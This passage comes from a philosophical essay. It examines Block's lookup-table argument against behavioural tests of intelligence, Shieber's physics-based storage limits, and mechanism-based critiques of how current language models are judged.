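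To keep the replies consistent, the programmers can imitate a particular person. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose errant nephew has brought her to the teletype to answer silly questions. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block's later and clearer account, calls her Aunt Bubbles. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, the stored reply might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor". If the judge types a row of random letters, she might reply that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. Each reply fits everything said so far because the programmers wrote it for exactly that conversation.

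By the neo-Turing definition this machine is intelligent, since it can reply sensibly to anything. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

The same argument applies to a machine with a body. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. Having such senses would be no reason to call the Martians unintelligent. The number of possible pictures of a given size is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could therefore list every possible sequence of sensations, store a suitable movement for each and use the list to control a robot. If Block is right about conversation, a behavioural threshold that requires practical tasks as well as talk faces the same counterexample.

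### How much the machine disqualifies

Block concludes that no capacity for behaviour, however wide, is sufficient for intelligence, but he allows that many different mechanisms could produce intelligence. In another of his examples, people trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. He compares the differences to engineering choices, such as whether a machine draws inferences directly from English sentences or first translates them into a logical notation. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent on the basis of such differences. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of process be incapable of producing intelligent behaviour. Block's argument therefore doesn't support the claim that working unlike a brain prevents an AI system from being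 intelligent.

Block says less about what disqualifies the table. He says its processing lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, and he wishes he could be more specific. He compares his task to refuting a definition of life that implies that paper clips are alive, which somebody can do without having a better definition. That is a fair way to refute a definition, but anyone who wants to set a threshold by mechanism needs to know how much richness is enough, and Block's example is only a case far below the threshold.

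Block also doubts that all unintelligent machines that seem intelligent have something in common. Near the end of the paper, he imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and makes a robot act accordingly. It needs no table of replies and could keep going for a decade by solving the same equations repeatedly. He suspects that it would only simulate thinking, but admits that his case for this is incomplete. Many people who are sure that the lookup table isn't intelligent will be much less sure about the simulation. That matters because a real machine is unlikely to be a pure lookup table.

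### Whose intelligence the replies display

Block says that all the intelligence the lookup-table machine displays belongs to its programmers. He does not think this is true of every machine that people build. A machine with its own methods of learning and solving problems would, he says, have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even if the parents did a great deal to produce it. But when the lookup-table machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation, and the other programmers might credit him with the cleverness.

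A related objection is that Block has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning, because people ordinarily judge intelligence by performance. He answers with an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and holds his own against both by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Anyone who learns this stops treating the games as evidence that Jones is good at chess. They can do so without changing what "good at chess" means, because ordinary usage already allows for performances that reflect somebody else's ability.

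In a footnote, however, Block denies that the machine is unintelligent because it echoes its programmers. He says that if a cosmic accident had produced the same tape without any programmers, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. His argument therefore depends on the simplicity of the process.

McDermott disputes that point. He asks the reader to grant that cognitive science might one day produce a computer model of a person that can converse for an hour. In an hour the model can receive only finitely many inputs and pass through finitely many states. An automatic procedure could in principle rewrite it as a table that lists the model's reply to every possible sequence of remarks, and no programmer would have thought of any of the replies. McDermott calls such a table an "optimized" version of the model. He argues that anyone who credits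 the model with beliefs should also credit the table with them, although the table would cover only an hour of conversation. In his view, people find the table stupid because they look at the trivial program that searches it and ignore the enormous structure of the table itself.

His argument is effective against the claim that the intelligence must be the programmers', but less convincing as a reason to think that the table itself is intelligent. Suppose somebody uses the school method of multiplication to fill in a table of 10,000 products. A machine that later looks up 47 × 36 and returns 1,692 does not multiply the numbers again. Similarly, if somebody fills in Aunt Bertha's table by running the model through every conversation, any thinking seems to happen then and not when the judge types a question. McDermott could reply that rules for rewriting programs might produce the table without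 running the model, and then it would be hard to say when the thinking happened. He concludes only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent.

### Whether people might be lookup tables

Block admits that he isn't sure what he would say if scientists discovered that people, himself included, process information exactly as his machine does. If "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, he would have to accept that his machine was intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would exist in that case without giving up atheism.

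This commits Block to the empirical claim that people do not work like his machine. He defends it with the example of a reader who thinks of an objection to his paper. If the lookup theory were true, somebody would already have recorded both the passage and the objection and put them in the reader's brain. Block calls this "patent nonsense" and adds that the experiments in any journal of cognitive psychology are also evidence against it.

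### An impossible machine as a counterexample

Block says his machine needs to be possible only in the sense that its description contains no contradiction. This is his reply to many people's first objection, that nobody could build it. The neo-Turing conception is meant to define intelligence, and a definition has to hold even in imaginary cases. Block later argued that if passing the Turing test were all there is to intelligence, an unintelligent machine that passes it would be as impossible as a married bachelor, whatever the laws of physics.

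The reply works against a definition of intelligence, but Turing may not have offered one. McDermott reports Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's argument that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks. A machine that cannot exist in the actual world is not a counterexample to that claim. Their response seems right. Block's machine counts against the view that behaviour constitutes intelligence, but it leaves open how good behaviour can be as evidence of intelligence.

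A different objection is that the programmers would not know how long to make the table if testers chose the length of each conversation at random. Block replies that people have a time limit too, since few could get through a test that lasted ninety years. The objector may answer that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, whereas the table would still run out. Block concedes this, but to state the difference, the objector has to distinguish the mechanism that handles language from the mechanisms of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist is not entitled to do that.

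He gives a similar answer to a proposal that Dennett pressed on him. Under this proposal, sensible replies count as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the computation required. This condition concerns how the system produces its replies, so anyone who adopts it has accepted a modest form of psychologism.

Someone who wants a purely behavioural definition can still accept the consequence and call the machine intelligent, as Legg and Hutter's definition suggests. Most people find the consequence hard to believe, perhaps partly because general intelligence is supposed to include coping with new problems, and a complete table already covers every problem. The machine gives the right answer to a question nobody has asked before, but only because the programmers had already considered that question along with all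 the others.

### Ben-Yami's reply

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in the processes that produce it. He compares its answers to a poetic dialogue in which one man whispers the lines. He thinks the example actually supports a version of behaviourism, and cites Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

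Whether this succeeds depends on what counts as behaviour. If behaviour means only which outputs follow which inputs, Ben-Yami cannot fault the machine's replies, because Block has stipulated that they are as sensible as a person's. But Ben-Yami may have a richer idea of behaviour in mind, on which asserting something and reciting it are different acts even if the words are the same. The machine plausibly only recites, but an observer with only the transcript could not tell. They would have to learn where the words come from, as the audience would have to notice the man whispering. This kind of behaviourism may be a good theory of intelligence, but it cannot support a threshold that testers apply to outputs alone.

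The man who whispers is also outside the speaker, so the example draws attention to where the words came from rather than to the speaker's internal processing. If the machine's tape came about by cosmic accident, as in Block's version, nobody supplied the words, and Ben-Yami would need another reason to deny that the machine is speaking for itself.

He could look for an ordinary failure in the machine's replies instead. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, his 1993 note on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he does not understand, argued that the man could not answer "What is the time?" A table of typed sentences has a similar weakness, since the text need not reveal the hour. Block considers the related case of current events and replies that an intelligent person might know nothing about them, like a Robinson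 Crusoe who has been away for twenty-five years. Similarly, Aunt Bertha could say that she had left her watch at home. A robot controlled by a larger table could look at a clock, because the sight of the clock would be among its listed inputs. The example therefore shows that a table of typed text alone cannot do everything a person can, but it does not show that every lookup machine's replies must reveal what it is.

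### What the table does to the odds

*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, calls memorisation the best argument against such tests and asks how a test could reveal that a machine had merely memorised its answers. Within the range that its table covers, it could not. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, is then 1:

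$$\frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid T)} = 1$$

Here $T$, the hypothesis that the system is a complete lookup table, replaces "not $I$". Each conversation multiplies the odds by 1, so a thousand more of the same kind would leave them unchanged. A flawless record might even favour the table slightly, because real people misread questions and get bored, as Block notes.

Behaviour can still distinguish between other possibilities. Suppose a tester thinks a machine is either a simple chatbot, an intelligent system or a complete lookup table. Before any test, the tester judges their relative probabilities to be 1,000,000 to 1,000 to 1, in that order. The chatbot has a 1 in 100 chance of passing each test, independently of the others, and the other two always pass. Each pass therefore divides the chatbot's relative probability by 100 and leaves the other two unchanged.

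| Tests passed | Chatbot | Intelligent system | Lookup table | Probability of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 90.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

Three conversations take the tester from near-certainty that the machine is unintelligent to near-certainty that it is intelligent. Further passes hardly matter. The probability that the machine is intelligent can never exceed 1,000/1,001, because no test of this kind can change the odds of 1,000 to 1 between the intelligent system and the table. If the tester had started by giving both a weight of 1,000, the probability could never have exceeded 50 per cent. With a weight of one in a billion for the table, the ceiling would be too close to certainty to notice.

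The ratio stays at 1 only while the test remains within the table. A machine whose table covers one hour has no replies stored for the second, so a tester who continues without warning can rule it out. No single finite table would pass every test. Block answers that programmers could keep recording new conversations on tape the machine has already used. They would never see the tester's remarks, so the machine would still be the one responding. The tester then has to take seriously the possibility of a hidden staff who write replies to every possible remark, faster than the tester can type, for as long as the test goes on.

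So Block's argument supports "no amount of behaviour is enough" in the logical sense that behaviour never entails intelligence. On its own, it gives almost no support to the stronger claim that behaviour cannot even make intelligence probable, because that would require a lookup table to be a serious possibility before the test. Block doesn't claim that it is. In his later chapter he accepts that performance is evidence for the underlying competence, and he dismisses the idea that people are lookup tables because it is so improbable. Maudlin went further when he said that output alone could never persuade him. But a person who rejects lookup tables as absurd when judging people needs a reason to take them seriously when judging machines.

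The critic would have a stronger case with an unintelligent process that somebody might really have built and that passes nearly as often as an intelligent one. Block proposed a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of conversation trees with tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, some of whom ramble and forget what they were asked. McDermott replies that nobody has found a short list of tricks that would shrink the table substantially. He considers a judge who gives their name and says they will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name. A program that stores the name and retrieves it when asked can merge those branches into one, but it is no longer just a table, because it keeps track of something the judge has said.

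## Whether limits on size and memory rescue the behavioural test

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, defends the Turing test by pointing out that Block's lookup-table machine is far too large to exist. He accepts that the machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that weakening the guarantee very slightly is enough to rule out the machine.

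Others had already tried to weaken the guarantee. The philosopher James Moor suggested in 1976 that good performance is inductive evidence of intelligence. Douglas Stalker replied that a better explanation is that the machine is following a particular computational procedure. Shieber doubts that anyone can judge whether "it is intelligent" is a better explanation than "it is looking up the replies" without assuming the answer. He wanted to quantify the chance of error, so he borrowed a method from theoretical computer science.

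### Proof with a known chance of error

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier chooses some of her messages at random and accepts a small chance of being wrong, which she can calculate and can reduce by repeating the exchange.

In Shieber's example, the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines are really different, and not the same network with its dots rearranged. The verifier cannot check every rearrangement herself, because that would take too long. They proceed as follows:

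1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its dots and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover says which network it came from.
3. The verifier accepts the answer if it matches her coin toss.

If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is 1 in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million.

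Shieber offers this as an analogy and does not claim that the Turing test meets the mathematical definition. The interrogator is like the verifier, asking questions that the machine cannot predict. The machine has to convince her that it can reply sensibly in general and that it has not memorised a reply to everything.

### From a sample to a general capacity

A machine might pass one test by luck, as monkeys at typewriters might hit on sensible replies. Shieber compares the tester's problem to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at random. If three out of four darts hit red, the red region could still be fairly small. If it covered exactly half the board, at least three of the four would hit it 31% of the time. If 75 out of 100 darts hit red, the red region almost certainly covers more than half the board.

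The dartboard stands for all the sequences of remarks an interrogator might make. For the sake of argument, Shieber says a machine has a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to more than half of them, whether or not anyone ever tries them. He doesn't ask for 100%, since people sometimes fail to make sense too. The tester draws $k$ sequences at random and passes the machine if it replies sensibly to more than 75% of them.

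A machine without the general capacity should fail at least $k/2$ of these on average, but it has to fail fewer than $k/4$ to pass. A standard result called the Chernoff bound limits the probability of such a lucky run to $e^{-\mu\delta^2/2}$. Here $\mu$ is the expected number of failures, $k/2$, and $\delta$ is the proportion by which the actual number falls short of it, which is one half. So:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no general capacity}) < e^{-k/16}$$

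The chance of error is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000 tests. For 300 tests, Shieber gives 1 in $10^{10}$, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million. A stricter definition of general capacity would change the number of tests required, but the chance of error would still fall exponentially as the number of tests grows.

The calculation assumes that the tester picks sequences independently and with equal probability. Real interrogators ask whatever occurs to them, and those who mostly make small talk sample only a small part of the possible sequences. But an interrogator who follows up on suspicious answers may expose a weak machine sooner than random questions would.

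Only the questioner knows how she chose her questions. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner asks a program only about subjects she knows it can handle. The transcript looks impressive to an outsider but is not evidence of the program's general capacity. Anyone who reads about a successful Turing test therefore has to trust the people who ran it.

### How many seconds fit in the universe

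The second step is to show that the machine hasn't memorised its replies. A table that reproduces one transcript need only be about as long as the transcript, but a table with a general capacity needs replies for a large share of possible conversations, and the number of those grows exponentially with their length. The statistical step allows the tester to infer that a table would have to be the larger kind.

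Shieber adapts a proposal that Dennett put to Block, but he limits storage instead of search, because Block's machine can search its table easily enough. He proposes that a system is intelligent if it has the general capacity to reply sensibly and does not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A tester who knows the most that any machine could store can work out how long a conversation must be before no table could cover it.

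English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, the amount in a single yes-or-no choice. A text of $n$ characters is therefore one of roughly $2^n$ likely texts. At five characters a word and 200 words a minute, speech carries

$$\frac{1 \times 5 \times 200}{60} \approx 16.7 \text{ bits per second.}$$

Each extra second of the interrogator's speech multiplies the number of possible conversations by $2^{16.7}$, or about 100,000. A full minute allows about $10^{301}$. Only the interrogator's words count, because the table needs just one reply to each sequence of remarks. If both sides talk equally, the whole conversation lasts about twice as long as the interrogator's speech.

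For storage, Shieber allows one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about $10^{-35}$ metres. Storing anything on a smaller scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. At that density, the universe can hold at most $10^{184}$ bits, which he rounds up to $10^{200}$. A table of that size can only cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

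*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) gives more precise figures and allows for the time that signals take to travel. A memory as large as the universe would be useless in conversation because it would take billions of years to consult. If signals must be able to cross the memory during the test, the size of the universe no longer affects the result of the calculation.

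| Memory | Seconds of talk that a full table could cover |
|---|---|
| The observable universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 |
| The same, if the universe were ten times older | 37.2 |
| The largest memory that a signal could cross during the test | 27.1 |
| A ball the size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 |
| A ball with a radius of one mile, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 |
| A ball with a radius of one mile, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 |

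An error in converting the Planck length makes some of these figures too high, but only by about a quarter of a second. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits the last row much better than the others.

Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that his tapes could fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber answers with the holographic principle from work on quantum gravity, under which a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, a summary for AI researchers, Shieber (2006) uses the principle to put the capacity of the universe at about $10^{120}$ bits. In the later calculations, the same principle reduces 36.6 seconds to 24.5, or to about 18 when the time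 signals take to travel is included.

The result is hard to overturn by changing the physical assumptions, because the length of conversation a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its storage. If Shieber had underestimated the capacity of the universe by a factor of $10^{1000}$, a table could still cover only about 800 words, or four minutes of talk. An incomplete table doesn't help much either. Leaving out half of the conversations saves one bit, which adds 0.06 seconds of talk. A table that covers one conversation in a thousand gains 0.6 seconds but fails nearly every test.

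McDermott reached the same conclusion by counting the messages a judge might type. He limited each message to 500 characters and required it to consist mostly of common words, which left about $10^{367}$ possible messages. The observable universe contains about $2 \times 10^{185}$ Planck volumes, so a table of replies to the first message alone would not fit in it. His count is much higher than one based on a single bit per character because he includes every string his rules permit, even the unlikely ones, which an interrogator trying to expose a machine may well type.

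### The same sum for a language model

A language model stores what it has learnt in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. The base-2 logarithm of this is about 44, so a full table would cover about 2.6 seconds of talk, or nine words, even if every reply took only one bit. If the model could use only a quarter of its bits for memorising, the table would still cover 2.5 seconds. Covering one more second would require 100,000 times as many parameters. With an external database of $10^{24}$ bits, the table would still cover less than five seconds.

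These figures rule out a full table of replies as the explanation of GPT-4.5's success in the imitation game. Suppose an interrogator types four messages of ten words each. At five bits a word, there are $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, possible sequences of messages, and no computer could store a reply to each.

The same model has ample room to memorise the answers to a particular exam. At one bit per character, $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits could hold up to 16 trillion characters, or about 30 million books of half a million characters each. The space needed to store answers to known questions grows in proportion to the number of questions, not exponentially, so the limit on size does not prevent memorisation. Shieber's argument therefore protects only tests whose questions the machine could not have met beforehand, which excludes any fixed list of questions that may have been in the training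 data.

### Whether efficiency matters to philosophy

The argument depends on the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. A method's resource needs grow polynomially if they stay below some fixed power of the problem size $n$, such as $n^2$, and exponentially if they grow like $2^n$. The school method multiplies two $n$-digit numbers in about $n^2$ steps, which is 400 for 20-digit numbers. A table of all such products would need about $10^{40}$ entries.

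Philosophers often ask only whether a computer could do something in principle. The difference between 400 and $10^{40}$ doesn't matter to that question, because both are finite. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers should care about this difference, which he compares to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

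One of Aaronson's examples is about what it means to know a number. In 2011 the largest known prime was $2^{43{,}112{,}609} - 1$. The phrase "the first prime larger than $2^{43{,}112{,}609} - 1$" also describes exactly one number, and a computer could find it eventually, yet nobody would call that number known. Aaronson suggests that the difference is efficiency. Mathematicians have a fast way to write out the digits of the first number, but no fast way that provably gives them the second. If what we ordinarily call knowledge already depends on efficiency, it would not be strange if what we call understanding did too.

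Aaronson uses the lookup table mainly to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer can match human mathematicians. Aaronson assumes, generously, that people never need to exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits before deciding that somebody is conscious. A finite table could hold a suitable reply at every stage of every such exchange, so some program could pass the Turing test. Anyone who claims that computers could never pass must therefore argue that every successful program would need astronomical resources. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence that successful programs would have to be so large, and sees little hope of proving it.

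Aaronson is more cautious about whether efficiency makes a machine intelligent. Critics of Searle's Chinese room have argued that a giant table of replies would understand nothing, but that a compact program giving the same replies would have to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. On this view, the compact program would be sentient because it was compact. He finds the idea extremely interesting but is "reluctant to take a position".

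His caution seems sensible. A machine's compactness is more plausibly a sign of what makes it intelligent, such as general concepts that it reuses, than the source of its intelligence. Growth rates are also an awkward basis for judging a single test, because they describe how a program's needs change as conversations get longer, and any actual conversation has one length. Shieber avoids this second difficulty by comparing the table's size with the storage that physics allows.

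### Whether the table would lack intelligence anyway

McDermott's defence of the table, which treats it as an optimised version of a model of a person, challenges the assumption that size matters at all. He leaves conscious experience aside and considers only states such as beliefs. He also shows how the optimisation would work:

1. It starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha. The program repeatedly reads a message, consults its stored beliefs, replies and updates the beliefs.
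2. An automatic procedure adds a separate branch for each of the $10^{367}$ messages that the judge might type first.
3. The message is now fixed within each branch, so the procedure works out the reply in advance and puts it in place of the reasoning.
4. The procedure does the same for the next message in every branch, and continues until the hour is used up.

The result is equivalent to Block's table. Compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into machine instructions, routinely make small changes of this kind to make programs run faster. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

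The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence, since nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap of sand. The steps are also large. Each round multiplies the number of branches by about $10^{367}$, so the program is too large to fit in the universe after the first round.

McDermott supposes that the original program has a record that Bertha's husband is called Herb. The finished table has no such record, only the reply "Herb" in an enormous number of branches. Somebody who changed the name in the program would change all the related answers at once, but in the table they would have to correct every branch separately. Anyone who thinks a belief is one state that guides many different answers can say that the table has lost this belief. McDermott would answer that, over a single hour, a list of how the program would reply can describe everything it believes.

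A defender of the Turing test doesn't have to settle whether McDermott is right. If he is, the table may be intelligent and is no counterexample to the test. If he is wrong, Shieber's calculation still shows that no machine could contain the table.

### What a small machine could still be

Shieber's calculation excludes tables that list conversations one by one, but not collections of shallow rules. A rule that answers any sentence of the form "My X is Y" with "How long has your X been Y?" covers 100 million sentences if 10,000 words fit each gap. A program made of such rules can reply to exponentially many conversations without exponential storage, so the limits of physics do not rule it out.

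Such a program would also have to make sense, which ELIZA's rules soon fail to do. Block thought that memory-saving tricks could only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but he added, in a passage McDermott quotes, that they might postpone it past the point needed to simulate human conversation. McDermott wrote in 2013 that no program had come close to passing the Turing test, and he was sure that a chatbot couldn't. GPT-4.5 has since passed five-minute versions of the test. It is vastly larger than ELIZA and vastly smaller than Block's table, so its size doesn't settle whether it relies on deep principles or on very many shallow rules. Finding out would require harder tests or an examination of the model's internal mechanism.

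Shieber himself gives an example of a six-line program that stores almost nothing and can pass the Turing test without being intelligent. It takes part in two tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other judge, much as Jones copied moves between his two grandmasters. Testers can defeat it by cutting the machine off from other people, but to do so they have to know what the machine is connected to, which they can't learn from a transcript.

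The limit on storage concerns the inside of a machine, and Shieber agrees with Block that some such condition is necessary. Unlike Block, he thinks behaviour and the laws of physics can together show that a machine meets it. Testers would not need to open the machine to check, because any machine that fits in the universe is small enough. For the same reason, the condition cannot distinguish between any two machines that someone could build.

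Shieber claims to have answered Block's argument, but says he has not shown that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence. To show that, he would also need to establish that any system of feasible size that can reply sensibly to almost anything is intelligent. A critic who thinks shallow rules could produce such replies will reject that premise, and calculations about storage cannot prove it.

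## The case for a threshold set by internal mechanism

A program far smaller than Block's table can still be shallow, so people who distrust behavioural thresholds ask what goes on inside the machines that companies actually build. Some argue only that outputs are weak evidence of intelligence, while others specify what a generally intelligent system must contain.

### The same verdict on different grounds

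In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus expand their Nature reply to Chen and colleagues, arguing that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learnt to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do so with photographs they had never seen. This does not show that the pigeons could reason about people or use what they had learnt in any other task.

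Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that outputs alone cannot show whether a system has judgement, error correction and reliable generalisation, but they do not say which computations would produce these abilities. They judge current language models mainly by behavioural standards, such as coping with new situations and pursuing goals without supervision. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original meaning of AGI, although that definition does not restrict a system's internal workings. Much of their essay therefore supports harder tests rather than a threshold set by mechanism.

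Their main evidence about mechanism comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people and models rate news sources. In the larger part of the study, six models read the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and classified each as reliable or unreliable. Loru and colleagues compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news sites by published standards. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini classified about a third of those as unreliable.

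Some models did nearly as well without a site's homepage as with it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy when given the homepage and 0.78 when given only the web address. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. This suggests that the models relied heavily on associations with the outlet's name learned in training.

The other part of the study put people and a model through the same procedure:

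1. Choose five of six criteria for judging a news source, and rank them by importance.
2. Read the outlet's homepage and up to two of its articles.
3. Decide whether the outlet is reliable.

Fifty volunteers without special expertise did this in Rome, and so did a set of software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two groups could be compared on 27 Italian-language outlets, and both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put transparency about ownership among their top three criteria, whereas the volunteers rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

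This is an awkward example of different processes producing the same outputs, because the outputs differed. The model rated as unreliable 77% of the outlets that people rated as reliable. Its answers were closer to NewsGuard's, while the volunteers' showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that the model's focus on ownership also resembles the practice of professional fact-checkers. The experiment would support the argument better if experts had followed the procedure too, so that one could compare how experts and models reach the same verdicts.

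The study also did not observe anyone's process directly. Loru and colleagues inferred it from the criteria that people and models chose, the keywords that models gave as reasons and the test with web addresses. They are suitably cautious in saying that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors". Quattrociocchi goes much further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place". *Rumors of AGI's arrival* also describes people as withholding firm judgements where the models answered confidently. This is hard to reconcile with the study's procedure, which required everyone to give a final verdict of reliable or unreliable.

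The result with web addresses supports the argument most, but relying on a name is not in itself unintelligent. A person asked about a well-known newspaper would probably go by its reputation too. The worry is that a model might rely on the name when asked to assess the page, and that its explanation would not show this.

### What psychologists gained by asking about process

Konigsberg thinks that AI researchers are repeating a mistake from the history of psychology. From John B. Watson's 1913 manifesto until the late 1950s, behaviourists accepted only observable behaviour as scientific evidence and refused to speculate about what happened between stimulus and response. They could predict responses in controlled settings but struggled to explain language, planning and problem-solving.

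Konigsberg illustrates this with a 1958 experiment by Jean Berko. Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and the children called them "wugs". They could not have memorised this plural, because Berko had made up the word. Children also say "goed", which they are unlikely to have copied from adults. The natural explanation is that they apply rules, but behaviourists had excluded internal rules from science.

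Konigsberg describes the corresponding problem for AI. For any output $o$, there is a set $M(o)$ of mechanisms that could have produced it. A tester sees $o$ but not which mechanism produced it. If the set includes both reasoning and memorisation, and only one of them deserves to be called intelligence, the output does not show whether the system is intelligent. He concludes that behaviour is necessary for attributing intelligence but not sufficient.

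He would add several kinds of evidence:

- how a system responds when testers change details of a problem that should not matter;
- whether what it learnt in one field helps it in another;
- how its abilities and errors develop during training;
- which internal components are active while it works, and what it can no longer do when researchers disable them.

Konigsberg cites an experiment in which researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence into school maths problems without changing the correct answers. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models of its time fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. He takes this as a sign of memorisation, because a person who understands arithmetic would ignore the extra sentence. The result is some evidence of memorisation, though irrelevant numbers can also mislead schoolchildren who do understand addition.

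Asking a model to explain its reasoning is less helpful, because the explanation is another output that researchers need some other way to check. Konigsberg mentions experiments in which a hint about the answer changed a model's conclusion, although the hint never appeared in its written reasoning.

Only the last kind of evidence on Konigsberg's list requires anyone to look inside a system. The others are all behaviour, as is a child's saying "wugs". Konigsberg believes that researchers leave the behavioural framework as soon as they use such results to choose between hypotheses about process, but Turing's oral examiner used follow-up questions for the same purpose. A defender of behavioural thresholds can therefore accept most of Konigsberg's programme as a way to design better tests. The two sides would disagree about a system that passed all of those tests but was then found to work by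 retrieval. Konigsberg would have to stop calling that system intelligent, while Legg and Hutter would not.

Konigsberg also objects that companies train models with feedback from people, who prefer answers that seem thoughtful. The training therefore rewards the appearance of intelligence, which testers then treat as proof. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly argues that it is circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests. The objection is strongest for conversation and essays, which people judge by how they read. It is much weaker for mathematical proofs, because their validity doesn't depend on how thoughtful they sound.

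Salvaggio suggests that intelligence is "an inner state that makes discernment possible", which involves producing and resolving doubt. He admits that others may describe it differently. This state cannot serve as a threshold without an account of what it consists of, because a tester could not tell which machines have it.

### Thinking without doing anything

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, argued in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for *Aeon Magazine*, that behaviour alone cannot define AGI. His example is a brain cut off from all its inputs and outputs, which could still think and come up with explanations although an observer would see it do nothing.

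The example refutes the view that intelligence consists in what a system is actually doing. It is less effective against the view that intelligence is a capacity, because the brain would behave intelligently if somebody reconnected it, just as a paralysed person keeps the capacity to reply sensibly. Deutsch could respond that the brain has this capacity because of the thinking going on inside it. A behaviourist may accept that explanation and still say that "intelligence" refers to the capacity, not its cause.

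Deutsch bases his own view on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess at explanations and then criticise them, rather than deriving theories from data. An AGI would need to create new explanations in the same way. Deutsch complained in the essay that computer scientists were still trying to build minds on "essentially behaviourist lines", and he denied that apes show any hint of general intelligence by recognising themselves in a mirror. In his later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he pleads for an AGI to be left free to conjecture, as the collection's editor puts it. Neither his call for creativity nor his call for freedom identifies the algorithm an AGI would need.

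Deutsch did not rule out behavioural evidence either. In a public conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity (the long-standing problem of reconciling quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity) and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He added that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations".

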